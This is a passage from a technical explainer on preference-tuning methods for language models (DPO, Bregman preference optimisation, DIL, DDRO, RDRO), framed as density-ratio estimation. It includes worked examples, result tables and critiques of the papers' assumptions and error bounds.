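With h(R) = (R − 1)², this is the ordinary squared error. Other choices of h give the other standard density-ratio losses.

The difficulty is that nobody knows R_data for a given pair, because usually one person has judged it once. Apart from a constant, R_data enters the divergence only as a weight on h′(R). Averaging over pairs in their observed order with that weight is the same as averaging over pairs in the reverse order without it, and reversing a pair turns R into 1/R. The unknown ratio therefore disappears, leaving a loss that needs only the model's ratio:

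h′(R) × R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

Setting h(R) = [R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)] / 2 reduces this to log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss. For the blue-sky pair, the loss is log(7/6), or about 0.15, as before.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, every valid h leads to the same policy. Short of that ideal, h matters because it decides how much each pair counts during training. Kim and colleagues' preferred version, scaled Basu's power divergence, uses

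h(R) = (R^(1+λ) − R) / (s λ (1 + λ)),

where λ controls the weighting and s = 4 makes the first updates the same size as DPO's. Leaving out the factor β, a pair's weight under DPO is R / (1 + R), which fades as the model becomes confident. Under scaled Basu it is (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4, which for positive λ dips slightly and then grows as the model becomes confident. Both weights are 0.5 at the start of training. At R = 1/6, DPO's has dropped to 0.14, while scaled Basu's with λ = 0.5 has risen to 0.63.

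Scaled Basu still gives substantial weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin, whereas DPO gives them little. Pairs in the wrong order get even more weight. At R = 6, the weight is 3.8 under scaled Basu and 0.86 under DPO. Because of the growing weight on correctly ordered pairs, the scaled Basu loss for positive λ can fall without limit as the gap widens when a pair has a single label and no opposing one. DPO's gap has no finite optimum on such a pair either, but its loss and updates shrink toward zero. Under scaled Basu, the network's tendency to treat similar pairs alike, or stopping training early, limits the gap.

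### How well Bregman preference optimisation works

Kim and colleagues first compared losses on dialogue, using Pythia-2.8B (a small open model) and Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For every loss, they started training from the same instruction-tuned model and used the same beta, learning rate and batch size. GPT-4 judged the responses against the ones labellers had preferred in the dataset. Kim and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, overlap between samples, and the share of distinct words.

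| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| KLIEP (a classical ratio loss) | 48.5% | 2.90 |
| Least squares | 50.5% | 2.91 |
| Scaled Basu | 57.0% | 3.01 |

Scaled Basu was the only loss that beat DPO on every measure of quality and diversity. Losses from two rival families tended to improve one at the expense of the other. Replacing DPO's KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, for example, raised the win rate to 53.5% but cut entropy to 2.37. All of these losses estimate a ratio, yet the classical ones barely differed from DPO, which suggests that the weighting matters more than the choice to estimate a ratio. The reported win rates are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 test prompts. With that many prompts, chance alone could easily move a rate by three or four points.

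On summarising Reddit posts with the larger GPT-J, scaled Basu won 61% of comparisons with the preferred summaries and DPO won 47%.

Kim and colleagues obtained their best-known result by applying their loss on top of SimPO, a variant of DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way had a 55.9% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length. Plain DPO scored 48.2% and SimPO alone scored 53.7%, so the new loss added 2.2 points. SimPO has no reference policy and scores a response by its average log probability per token, so this model was not estimating a density ratio relative to the reference policy. In a cleaner comparison with Mistral-7B, replacing DPO's loss while keeping its ratio raised the score from 15.1% to 19.1%.

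*BSO* (2026) applies the same ratio-matching approach to safety tuning.

### Choosing a divergence between policies

Bregman preference optimisation measures errors in the odds for each pair. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses f-divergences to measure how far the whole tuned policy is from the optimal policy π*. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio of one policy to the other, and both directions of KL are examples.

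Computing this distance requires rewards and normalisers. Han and colleagues approximate the normalisers by treating a few sampled responses as if they were the only possible ones. When they have only a pair of responses and no reward scores, they also set the probability that the preferred response wins to nearly 1.

Choosing f(u) = −log u gives DPO. This choice corresponds to the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), although Han and colleagues call it reverse because they order the two policies differently. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), so the two methods can produce different models when the network can't represent π*.

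Kim and colleagues object that, for other choices of f, the approximation for pairs changes which policy is best, as well as how training approaches it. Suppose 75% of labellers prefer one response to another. DPO's loss is lowest when the model predicts 75%. With Jeffrey's divergence (the sum of the two KL divergences), the simplified loss that Kim and colleagues analyse is lowest when the model predicts about 65%.

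### Preferences over tokens

A language model chooses one token at a time, but DPO compares whole responses. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley–Terry model to tokens in a method called token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO). At each position, the method compares the next token in the preferred response with the next token in the rejected one, each given the earlier text of its own response. One variant, TBPO-Q, scores a token by the reward expected if the reference policy finishes the response. The other, TBPO-A, scores it by how far that expected reward exceeds the average over possible next tokens.

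Because the two tokens follow different text, their normalisers differ and no longer cancel. TBPO multiplies the ratio by a correction, which is the normaliser after the rejected text divided by the normaliser after the preferred text. TBPO-Q trains a small extra network to estimate this correction. TBPO-A rewrites it as a difference between two KL divergences and estimates those from the policies. Training uses the scaled Basu loss, averaged over positions up to the length of the shorter response, so the end of the longer response doesn't affect the loss.

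The underlying model of preferences is questionable. Nguyen and colleagues define the chance that one partial response beats another as the product of the chances for its tokens. If the preferred response has an 80% chance of winning at each of two positions, its overall chance is 64%. The other response's chance is 20% × 20%, or 4%, which leaves 32% assigned to neither outcome. Labellers also never compared the tenth token of one answer with the tenth token of another. Nguyen and colleagues fairly describe the method as a surrogate for preferences over whole responses.

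The method still did well in the paper's tests. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5 after tuning with TBPO-A, 66.2 with DPO and 67.9 with TDPO, an earlier token-level method. TBPO-Q came within 0.2 points of TBPO-A. On 200 held-out dialogue prompts, the TBPO models had the highest length-corrected win rates, gave shorter responses than models tuned with the other methods, and kept more diversity than the DPO model.

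Nguyen and colleagues also ran Kim and colleagues' scaled Basu loss on whole responses. On the two models they tried, it averaged below DPO, by 1.0 point on Mistral 7B and 0.5 on Llama 3 8B. These results show that the loss's gains over DPO are not general. They don't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because these benchmarks test knowledge and arithmetic more than chat.

### Imitating the preferred responses

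Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, drop the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, direct imitation learning (DIL), aims to make the tuned model reproduce the distribution of preferred responses. The density ratio is therefore a response's probability among preferred responses divided by its probability under the reference policy. Multiplying the reference policy by this ratio gives probabilities that already sum to one, so Z equals 1 and doesn't need to cancel. The loss can therefore treat each response separately and, in theory, determine its probability as well as the odds between responses.

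With the least-squares version of the Bregman loss, DIL minimises the average of

−w(x, preferred) + ½ w(x, rejected)².

The objective has no beta. Its second term should be an average over samples from the reference policy, but Xiao and colleagues treat the rejected responses as those samples. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026), which extends DIL to agents that act over several turns, states the same assumption explicitly.

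The substitution changes the answer a lot. Suppose the reference policy gives the precise response 20% of the time, we draw pairs from it, and labellers always prefer precise responses to vague ones. Precise responses then make up 36% of the preferred responses and 4% of the rejected ones. A model that imitates the preferred responses should be precise 36% of the time, a density ratio of 1.8. With rejected responses in the second term, the loss is lowest for a model that is always precise.

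This may explain why the substitution works well in practice. When both responses come from the reference policy, picking the better one is best-of-two sampling, which can at most double any response's probability. Imitating the preferred responses exactly would therefore be a very mild form of tuning. Xiao and colleagues mention that the second term could use both the preferred and the rejected responses, which would give the correct average in this example. They used only the rejected ones because they wanted to make those less likely.

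Xiao and colleagues also derive DPO's loss without assuming Bradley–Terry, as the loss of a classifier that distinguishes a preferred response from a reference sample. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training recovers the log ratio of the preferred to the rejected distribution if the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt. Choosing the better of two samples breaks that independence. In the example above, a preferred vague response always comes with a rejected vague one.

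In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the probability of preferred responses fell less under DIL than under DPO or SimPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 46.3 to 38.7, while DIL raised it to 49.0. Xiao and colleagues suggest that DPO may be unsuited to improving reasoning, but in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the GSM8K score of another instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B from 68.7 to 74.2. DPO's effect on the score therefore depends on the starting model, the data or the settings.

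The baselines differ a lot between papers in general. The developers of f-PO, Bregman preference optimisation and DIL all tuned Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the preferred responses:

| Source | DPO | Its own method |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 48.5% | 57.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 59.4% | 65.0% |

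DPO's win rate varies by 22 points across papers, more than any reported improvement over it. The set-ups were not identical (Han and colleagues used only the helpfulness data and took their DPO figure from an earlier paper), but a new loss that beats the DPO result in one paper could lose to the DPO result in another.

### When people do not follow Bradley–Terry

DPO represents preferences as differences between scores, so the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each preference has log odds of about 1, so Bradley–Terry requires log odds of about 2 for A over C, or 88%. Suppose labellers actually choose A over C 75% of the time. No set of scores fits all three figures, even though nobody's preferences are circular and everyone can agree that A is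 best. If the three pairs are equally common, DPO's best fit is 67% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 81% for A over C.

Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure with the "triangle-curl". For any three responses, they add the log odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. Bradley–Terry holds exactly when this sum is zero for every triple. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.1, or 0.9. The triangle-curl is the average of the squared sums. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can remove the error from approximating the scores poorly, but not the error due to the curl. When probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the curl sets a minimum gap between DPO's loss and the best possible loss.

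The estimated ratio still has a meaning in these cases, but a less useful one. The closest score for a response, in the least-squares sense, is its average log odds of beating a random response from the comparison data. β log w then describes roughly how well a response does against the others in the dataset, so its estimated quality changes when those other responses change, even if no labeller has changed their mind.

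Circular (intransitive) preferences make this worse. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that averaged preferences can be circular even when each individual's are consistent. Suppose labellers as a group choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, DPO gives the responses equal scores and leaves the reference policy unchanged. If it contains almost no comparisons of C with A, the scores DPO fits to the other pairs imply that A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1. Tuning at β = 0.1 then multiplies the model's odds of producing A rather than C by about 3,300, although most labellers prefer C.

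The mix of pairs can skew DPO's estimate even when Bradley–Terry holds, because real networks can't adjust every response separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy makes them equally likely, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits them by raising the probability of the first, which lowers the probability of the second, the best response. At β = 2, the probabilities become about 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.88.

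Reinforcement learning with the true reward would move the same parameter in the opposite direction, because its objective averages over the model's own outputs rather than the labeled pairs. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to DPO's loss so that fitting the comparisons no longer requires distorting the model's probabilities. They report better agreement with held-out human preferences than with plain DPO.

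## Estimating the ratio from separate good and bad examples

Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), which Higuchi and Suzuki proposed in 2025, learns from two separate sets of responses, one labelled good and one labelled bad. It does not need pairs or the Bradley–Terry model. DDRO trains the language model to estimate how common each response is in one set relative to the other. A model that estimated this ratio perfectly would generate responses with the same distribution as the good set.

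### The mixture assumption

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt many times and labellers sort the answers. If a share α of them are good, then

π_ref(y | x) = α × p_good(y | x) + (1 − α) × p_bad(y | x),

where p_good and p_bad are the distributions of responses in the two piles. When the responses really come from the reference policy, this is true by definition for each prompt. The assumption is that α is the same for every prompt.

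Dividing by p_good and rearranging gives

p_bad / p_good = (π_ref / p_good − α) / (1 − α).

The left side has two unknown distributions and the right side has only one. DDRO puts the model in training in place of p_good, so that π_ref / p_good becomes 1/w, the inverse of the density ratio. The model's estimate of the bad-to-good ratio is then

g = (1/w − α) / (1 − α).

In the blue-sky example, labellers marked 200 of 1,000 responses as good, so α is 0.2. For the precise response, w should be 3, which gives g = (1/3 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 1/6. This equals the precise response's share of the bad pile (10%) divided by its share of the good pile (60%). For the vague response, w should be 0.5, which gives g = 2.25, and the shares are 90% and 40%. At the start of training, w is 1 everywhere, so g is also 1.

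### From the ratio to a loss

DDRO measures the mismatch between g and the true ratio g* with a Bregman divergence, averaged over the good pile. As in Kim and colleagues' loss for pairs, the unknown true ratio enters only as a weight on h′(g), apart from a constant. Since g* is p_bad / p_good, averaging over good responses with this weight is the same as averaging over bad responses with no weight. The loss becomes

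E_good[h′(g) × g − h(g)] − E_bad[h′(g)],

and we can compute both averages from the data. Different choices of h give the classical estimators, as Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, showed.

| Estimator | h(g) | Loss, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | g log g − (1 + g) log(1 + g) | E_good[log(1 + g)] + E_bad[log(1 + 1/g)] |
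| KLIEP | g log g − g | E_good[g] − E_bad[log g] |
| Least-squares fitting | (g − 1)² / 2 | ½ E_good[g²] − E_bad[g] |

DDRO uses logistic regression. If the piles are equally large, a response with ratio g has a 1/(1 + g) chance of coming from the good pile. Each term in the loss is minus the log of the probability given to the correct pile. In the blue-sky example, the loss starts at 1.39 and has a minimum of 1.09, when the model gives the precise response 60% of the time.

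Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues developed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) to correct for covariate shift, and described it in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*. In a 2010 review, Sugiyama and colleagues write that logistic regression has the lowest variance in large samples if the model can represent the true ratio exactly. They expect that it usually can't, and in that case they prefer direct ratio matching, the family that includes KLIEP and least squares.

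However, KLIEP and least squares are riskier with neural networks. Their losses can fall without limit if g keeps growing on the bad training responses, and a large network can memorise those responses and push their probabilities toward zero without changing much on the good ones. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this train-loss hacking. The logistic loss has a lower bound, but they found that even with such losses a flexible network tends to push its estimates to the largest value it can output. In a related result for pairs, *BSO* finds that when a model orders a pair very wrongly, the pair's weight levels off under logistic regression, but grows in proportion to the ratio under KLIEP and to its square under least squares.

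### What consistency promises

An estimator is statistically consistent if it converges to the truth as the amount of data grows. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO's original loss has this property. The tuned model converges to p_good if the mixture assumption holds, the network can represent p_good, and the density ratio is bounded. With N good and M bad examples, their bound on the squared error shrinks like 1/√N + 1/√M, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples of each kind.

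Converging to p_good is different from finding the best response. By Bayes' rule, the target density ratio is

w = P(labellers mark the response good) / α.

Labellers mark 60% of precise responses and 10% of vague ones as good, so the target ratios are 3 and 0.5. A model that matched these ratios exactly would still give the vague answer 40% of the time, even though labellers reject 90% of vague answers. Maximising reward without a penalty would eliminate the vague answer.

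This is the Bayesian posterior that Korbak and colleagues described, with β set to 1 and labellers' approval as the evidence instead of an unobserved "optimality". The target is mild, though, because no response can have more than a 100% chance of approval, so none can become more than 1/α times as likely. If labellers approve 39% of responses (α = 0.39), the limit is about 2.6.

DDRO also doesn't resolve circular preferences, even though it doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Suppose a response counts as good if it beats one of the other two, chosen at random. Every response is then good half the time, so p_good equals the reference policy and DDRO changes nothing, like DPO with equally common pairs.

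When labels come from longer rankings, the ratio can put responses in the wrong order. A middling response is added to the good set when it beats something worse and to the bad set when it loses to something better. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) proves that the good-to-bad ratio follows the true ranking if, for any two ranks, the higher one has at least as large a share of its weight in the good set. This condition can fail if, for example, most comparisons are between the best response and the second best, because the second best then appears mainly as a loser and can get a lower ratio than the third.

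### When the share of good responses varies

A reference policy might answer easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. If easy and hard questions are equally common, α is 0.5 overall. On a hard question, a model that is always right gives the correct answer 10 times as often as the reference policy, so w = 10. With these values, DDRO's formula gives g = −0.8, but a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so the formula excludes the model we want.

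A varying share also violates the theory's assumption that both piles contain the same mix of prompts. If developers sample responses and sort them, hard questions will make up more of the bad pile than of the good one.

Developers often use public datasets whose responses came from models other than the reference policy. There may then be no α for which the good and bad examples combine to match the reference policy. The share of good examples may also reflect how the dataset was built. For example, splitting preference pairs into single labelled responses always gives an α of 0.5, however good or bad the reference policy is.

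### Why the gradients spike

At α = 0.5, DDRO's loss takes a simple form. A good example contributes −log w plus a constant, which is the ordinary loss for imitating a response. A bad example contributes

−log(1 − w/2).

This loss rises to infinity as w approaches 2 and is undefined above 2. For a bad example, the gradient of the loss with respect to log w is w / (2 − w), which is 1 at the start of training, 3 when w is 1.5 and 199 when w is 1.99.

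Training brings the model close to this point when good and bad responses barely overlap. If a kind of response appears only among the good examples, its correct density ratio is 1/α, or 2. A network that raises the probability of such responses will also raise the probability of bad ones that resemble them. Making each token of a 100-token response 0.7% more likely doubles the whole response's probability. One bad example near the limit can then outweigh the rest of its batch.

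In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Hiroshi Takahashi and colleagues at NTT attribute the instability to the bad-to-good ratio, g, diverging where the distributions of good and bad examples have different supports. With the logistic loss, however, the gradients spike where g approaches zero and its inverse, the good-to-bad ratio, diverges, but stay moderate when g is very large.

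The usual remedy for spikes is gradient clipping, which shrinks updates that are too large. But clipping acts on the sum of the examples' gradients, so, as Takahashi and colleagues point out, one extreme example can still determine the direction of the update.

### The stabilising transform

To reduce the spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki replaced each example's loss ℓ with log σ(ℓ). This multiplies the example's gradient by 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ)), so examples with a large loss have less influence. At α = 0.5, a bad example's gradient becomes w / (4 − w), which is only 1 where the original gradient was infinite.

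The transform also changes which model minimizes the loss. In the blue-sky example, the original loss is lowest when the model is precise 60% of the time. The transformed loss keeps falling beyond that, from −0.97 at 60% to −1.03 at 90% and −1.04 at 100%. It is lowest when the model never gives the vague answer, even though vague answers make up 40% of the good pile. As the model gives vague answers less often, their loss grows and they influence training less.

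More data would not correct this, because the consistency theorem covers only the original loss. DDRO's full objective also includes a KL penalty toward the reference policy, which could limit the drift. But Higuchi and Suzuki left the penalty out of the gradient to keep training stable, so beta has no effect on the updates.

### Relative density ratio optimisation

Takahashi and colleagues wanted a loss that is stable without such a transform. Their method, relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO), compares the good pile with the mixture of both piles instead of with the bad pile:

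p_good / (α × p_good + (1 − α) × p_bad).

The denominator is always at least α × p_good, so the ratio never exceeds 1/α. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, introduced this quantity because ordinary ratios diverge even in very simple cases. For two bell curves of equal width with slightly different centres, the ratio grows without limit towards one tail. They showed that the estimation error depends on the ratio's largest value, so a bounded ratio is easier to learn.

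Yamada and colleagues chose α freely and built the mixture themselves. In preference tuning, the mixture assumption says that the denominator is already the reference policy. The relative ratio is then p_good / π_ref, and the model's estimate of it is simply w. RDRO applies logistic regression to w:

E_ref[log(1 + w)] + E_good[log(1 + 1/w)].

Takahashi and colleagues replace the average over the reference policy with α times the average over the good pile plus 1 − α times the average over the bad pile. This gives a loss of (1 + α) log(1 + w) − log w for each good example and (1 − α) log(1 + w) for each bad one. Developers could instead estimate the reference average by sampling from the reference policy, which would remove the need for α and the bad pile. Takahashi and colleagues suggest using unlabelled responses in future work.

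The gradients stay small for both kinds of example. The table shows the coefficient on the gradient of log π at α = 0.5. A negative coefficient raises a response's probability and a positive one lowers it.

| w | DDRO, bad example | DDRO with transform, bad example | RDRO, bad example | RDRO, good example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
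| 1.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| 1.99 | 199 | 0.99 | 0.33 | −0.002 |

For any α, RDRO's coefficient lies between −1 and α for a good example and between 0 and 1 − α for a bad one. When α = 1/2, the coefficient for a good example reaches zero at w = 2 and turns positive above that, so training pushes the response's probability back down. The limit would be the same with KLIEP or least squares in place of logistic regression, because the loss on a good example would still be lowest at w = 1/α. Kato and Teshima's remedy for train-loss hacking has a similar limit, and it requires developers to supply an upper bound on the true ratio.

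Takahashi and colleagues say that DDRO's transform "arises naturally" in RDRO, since both contain the function log(1 + exp(t)). But DDRO applies it to an example's loss, while RDRO applies it to the log density ratio. In the blue-sky example, RDRO's loss is lowest at 60%, the correct answer.

The limit does harm when α is wrong for a prompt. For example, a dataset might have one correct and one incorrect answer for every prompt, including the hard question that the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time. With α at 0.5, RDRO's loss is lowest when the model answers that question correctly about 26% of the time, even though every good example is correct. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that a constant α is a limitation and propose estimating it separately for each prompt.

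They also describe α as a regularisation parameter, since a larger α keeps the model closer to the reference policy, as a larger beta does. But α is also supposed to be a property of the data, so a developer who changes it to get more or less tuning is no longer estimating p_good.

### Comparing the error bounds

Both methods have bounds on the average squared difference between the tuned model's probabilities and p_good, taken over good responses. If the network can represent p_good, the bounds are

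- DDRO: [2(1 − α)² / (α² m² μ)] × 4C′ × (R_N + R_M)
- RDRO: [2 / (αμ)] × 4C × (α R_N + (1 − α) R_M)

Here m is the smallest non-zero probability of any response under p_good, and μ measures how strongly curved h is. R_N and R_M measure how easily the network can fit random noise in N good and M bad examples, and usually shrink like 1/√N and 1/√M. C′ and C measure how fast each loss can change. C′ grows with the largest bad-to-good ratio, while C grows only with 1/α.

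With α at 0.5, the leading factor is 2/(m²μ) for DDRO and 4/μ for RDRO. If m, the probability of the rarest good response, is 0.001, DDRO's factor is 500,000 times as large as RDRO's. If that response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, m is about 10⁻³⁰ and DDRO's factor is about 10⁶⁰, which makes the bound useless for any dataset.

RDRO's bound is weaker than it looks because it limits the absolute difference between the probabilities of whole responses. If two models never give any response a probability above 10⁻³⁰, the squared difference is at most 10⁻⁶⁰, even if one writes good answers and the other writes nonsense. An intermediate step in the proof is more informative because it shows that the loss limits the average squared error in the density ratio itself.

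The proof also has a gap because it measures the network's flexibility by its probabilities, π, while the loss depends on π / π_ref. Accounting for the division would bring back a factor of 1/π_ref, which is enormous for long responses. Measuring the flexibility of the ratios could still give convergence, but the claimed advantage over DDRO would need a new proof. RDRO's limit on each example's gradient coefficient is a better supported advantage, since it follows directly from the loss.

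### How well the methods work

Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with DDRO and with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also learns from single labelled responses but assumes a model of human judgement from behavioural economics. They tuned four instruction-tuned models on two datasets. UF-G has 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses, with one response per prompt. MIX-14K has 6,750 of each, made by splitting pairs, so every prompt has both. They set α to the share of good examples, which is 0.39 in UF-G and 0.5 in MIX-14K. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, in per cent, averaged over three training runs. DPO used the original pairs.

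| Dataset and model | KTO | DDRO | RDRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | – |
| UF-G, Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | – |
| UF-G, Llama 3 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | – |
| UF-G, Llama 3 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | – |
| MIX-14K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| MIX-14K, Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| MIX-14K, Llama 3 3B | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
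| MIX-14K, Llama 3 8B | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

On UF-G, RDRO had the highest average for every model, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant for the two Llama models. On MIX-14K, it had no clear advantage over DDRO, and DPO did much better on both Qwen models. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that having both kinds of response for each prompt makes the task easier for every method.

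The results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, follow a similar pattern. After training on UF-G, Llama 3 8B scored 70.1% with RDRO, 61.5% with DDRO and 19.0% with KTO. After training on MIX-14K, the corresponding scores were 69.4%, 69.9% and 66.8%. KTO's low score after training on UF-G may be partly due to its settings, since all the methods used the same learning rate. On AlpacaEval, KTO matched or slightly beat DDRO in three of the eight comparisons.

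The experiments are weak evidence that RDRO's gains come from consistency. RDRO beat DDRO on UF-G at every value of α that Takahashi and colleagues tried, and most of those values must be wrong if α is the true share of good responses. RDRO more likely does better because it limits how much training changes the model. When Llama 3 8B was trained on UF-G, DDRO moved the log density ratios of both good and bad responses far from zero. RDRO moved them less while still widening the gap between them.

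## What happens to responses the base model rarely produces

The losses for pairs and for labelled examples are averages over sampled responses, so they constrain the density ratio only at those responses. If a response appears in neither of the samples being compared, different values of the ratio there fit the data equally well, and statisticians say the ratio is not identified. The estimate then depends on how the network generalises.

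In the example with four responses, D has the highest reward but a reference probability of only 0.001. Developers who draw 1,000 responses from the reference policy have a 37% chance of never seeing D. Suppose they miss it and run DPO with β = 1 on accurate comparisons of A, B and C. Suppose also that the model is a table with one adjustable score per response, and that a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Training never changes D's score, and D's density ratio rises to 1.26 only because the probabilities have to sum to one. The correct ratio is 24.8 if D's reward is 4 and less than 0.01 if it is −4, but the table gives 1.26 in both cases.

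A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on A, B and C also changes the probability of D. This helps if D shares the qualities that made labellers choose C, but does harm if D only looks similar to C.

### Exact and effective support

Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, the same exponentiate-and-rescale step as in the table, which never gives exactly zero. The exact support of the reference policy therefore includes every possible string, so the density ratio is always defined. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include them.

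Effective support depends on how many samples are drawn. A response with probability 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, while one with probability one in a million has a 0.1% chance. Tuning can bring a response into effective support without changing the exact support. Common sampling settings can shrink the exact support, because they discard the least likely tokens at each step.

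### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Importance of Online Data* how well the reference policy has to cover other policies for tuning to work. They compared DPO, which trains offline on a fixed set of comparisons, with online reinforcement learning, which scores and penalises responses sampled from the model during training.

Global coverage means that no policy can have a density ratio above some constant. Since a policy could give the same rare response every time, the constant must be at least one divided by the smallest reference probability. That is 1,000 in the four-response example and vastly larger for text. Partial coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. At β = 1, the optimal policy in the example has a KL divergence of 0.34. No policy within that limit can give D a probability above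 about 9.4%, so the constant is about 94.

For each method, Song and colleagues bound how far the tuned model falls short of the best possible penalised reward. Both bounds multiply a coverage constant by the typical error of the learned rewards on reference responses. DPO's bound uses the global constant. The online bound uses the constant for policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference policy, where R is the largest absolute reward that the reward model can output. The limit is 2R/β because the reference policy has no penalty, so an optimal policy's penalty, which is β times its KL divergence, can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference policy, which is at most 2R.

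The advantage is small in the example. If we shift the rewards to run from −2 to 2, the distance at β = 1 is 4, and D's ratio can still reach about 670. When β is below about 0.58, every policy is close enough to qualify, and the two constants are the same. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL divergence still permits exponentially large ratios. A bounded reward gives a tighter limit if reinforcement learning reaches its exact optimum, because the reweighting formula then keeps every ratio below exp(2R/β), which is about 55 when β = 1. DPO has no comparable limit for unseen responses, since its loss includes density ratios only for responses in the dataset.

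Song and colleagues also show that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the third has zero probability under the reference policy and so also under the optimal policy. If β = 0.1 and DPO's implicit reward, β log w, is too low by just 0.01 for each of the first two responses, then log w is too low by 0.1, and the tuned model gives both about 90.5% of their correct probability. The other 9.5% has to go to the third response, which makes its density ratio and the KL divergence infinite and the penalised reward minus infinity. More comparisons of the first two responses wouldn't help, because an equal error in both rewards cancels in DPO's loss. An online method would sample the third response and incur the penalty.

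The infinity comes from the KL penalty, and the third response itself might be perfectly good. A softmax also never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, giving it 9.5% would add about 6.3 to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.63 reward points at β = 0.1. DPO's lack of control over unseen responses is a weakness, but for actual language models the loss in the theorem would be large rather than infinite.

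Xu, Fu and colleagues gave an earlier, simpler example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). The reference policy splits its probability between two responses, and the only comparison favours the first. A model that gives the first response 10%, the second 0% and an unseen third response 90% achieves the lowest possible DPO loss. Penalised reinforcement learning can't produce that model, because the reference policy gives the third response zero probability. Song and colleagues object that the example assumes labellers always make the same choice, which under Bradley–Terry requires an infinite gap in reward. Their own counterexample doesn't need that assumption.

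Xu and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on real data. They had trained their starting model on one instruction dataset, but the responses in the safety comparisons came from elsewhere. DPO raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to 55.4%, and PPO raised it to 99.5%. When they first trained the starting model on the safety dataset's safe responses, DPO reached 71.8%. In a separate run from that retrained model, they replaced the dataset's comparisons with newly sampled responses that a reward model labelled. Two rounds of DPO on these raised the share to 99.7%, but the responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

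These results fit the coverage explanation, but those on competitive programming fit it less well. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of CodeContests test problems before tuning, 22.4% after PPO, and none after DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples, labeled by running the programs against tests, reached only 3.2%. The fresh samples should have improved coverage, so something else must have contributed to the failure.

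### Measuring the penalty on the model's own responses

Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a second penalty to DPO, based on the KL divergence. HyPO estimates this divergence from the log density ratios of responses the model generates during training. The method needs no labels for these responses and no separate reward model, but generating them makes training slower than plain DPO.

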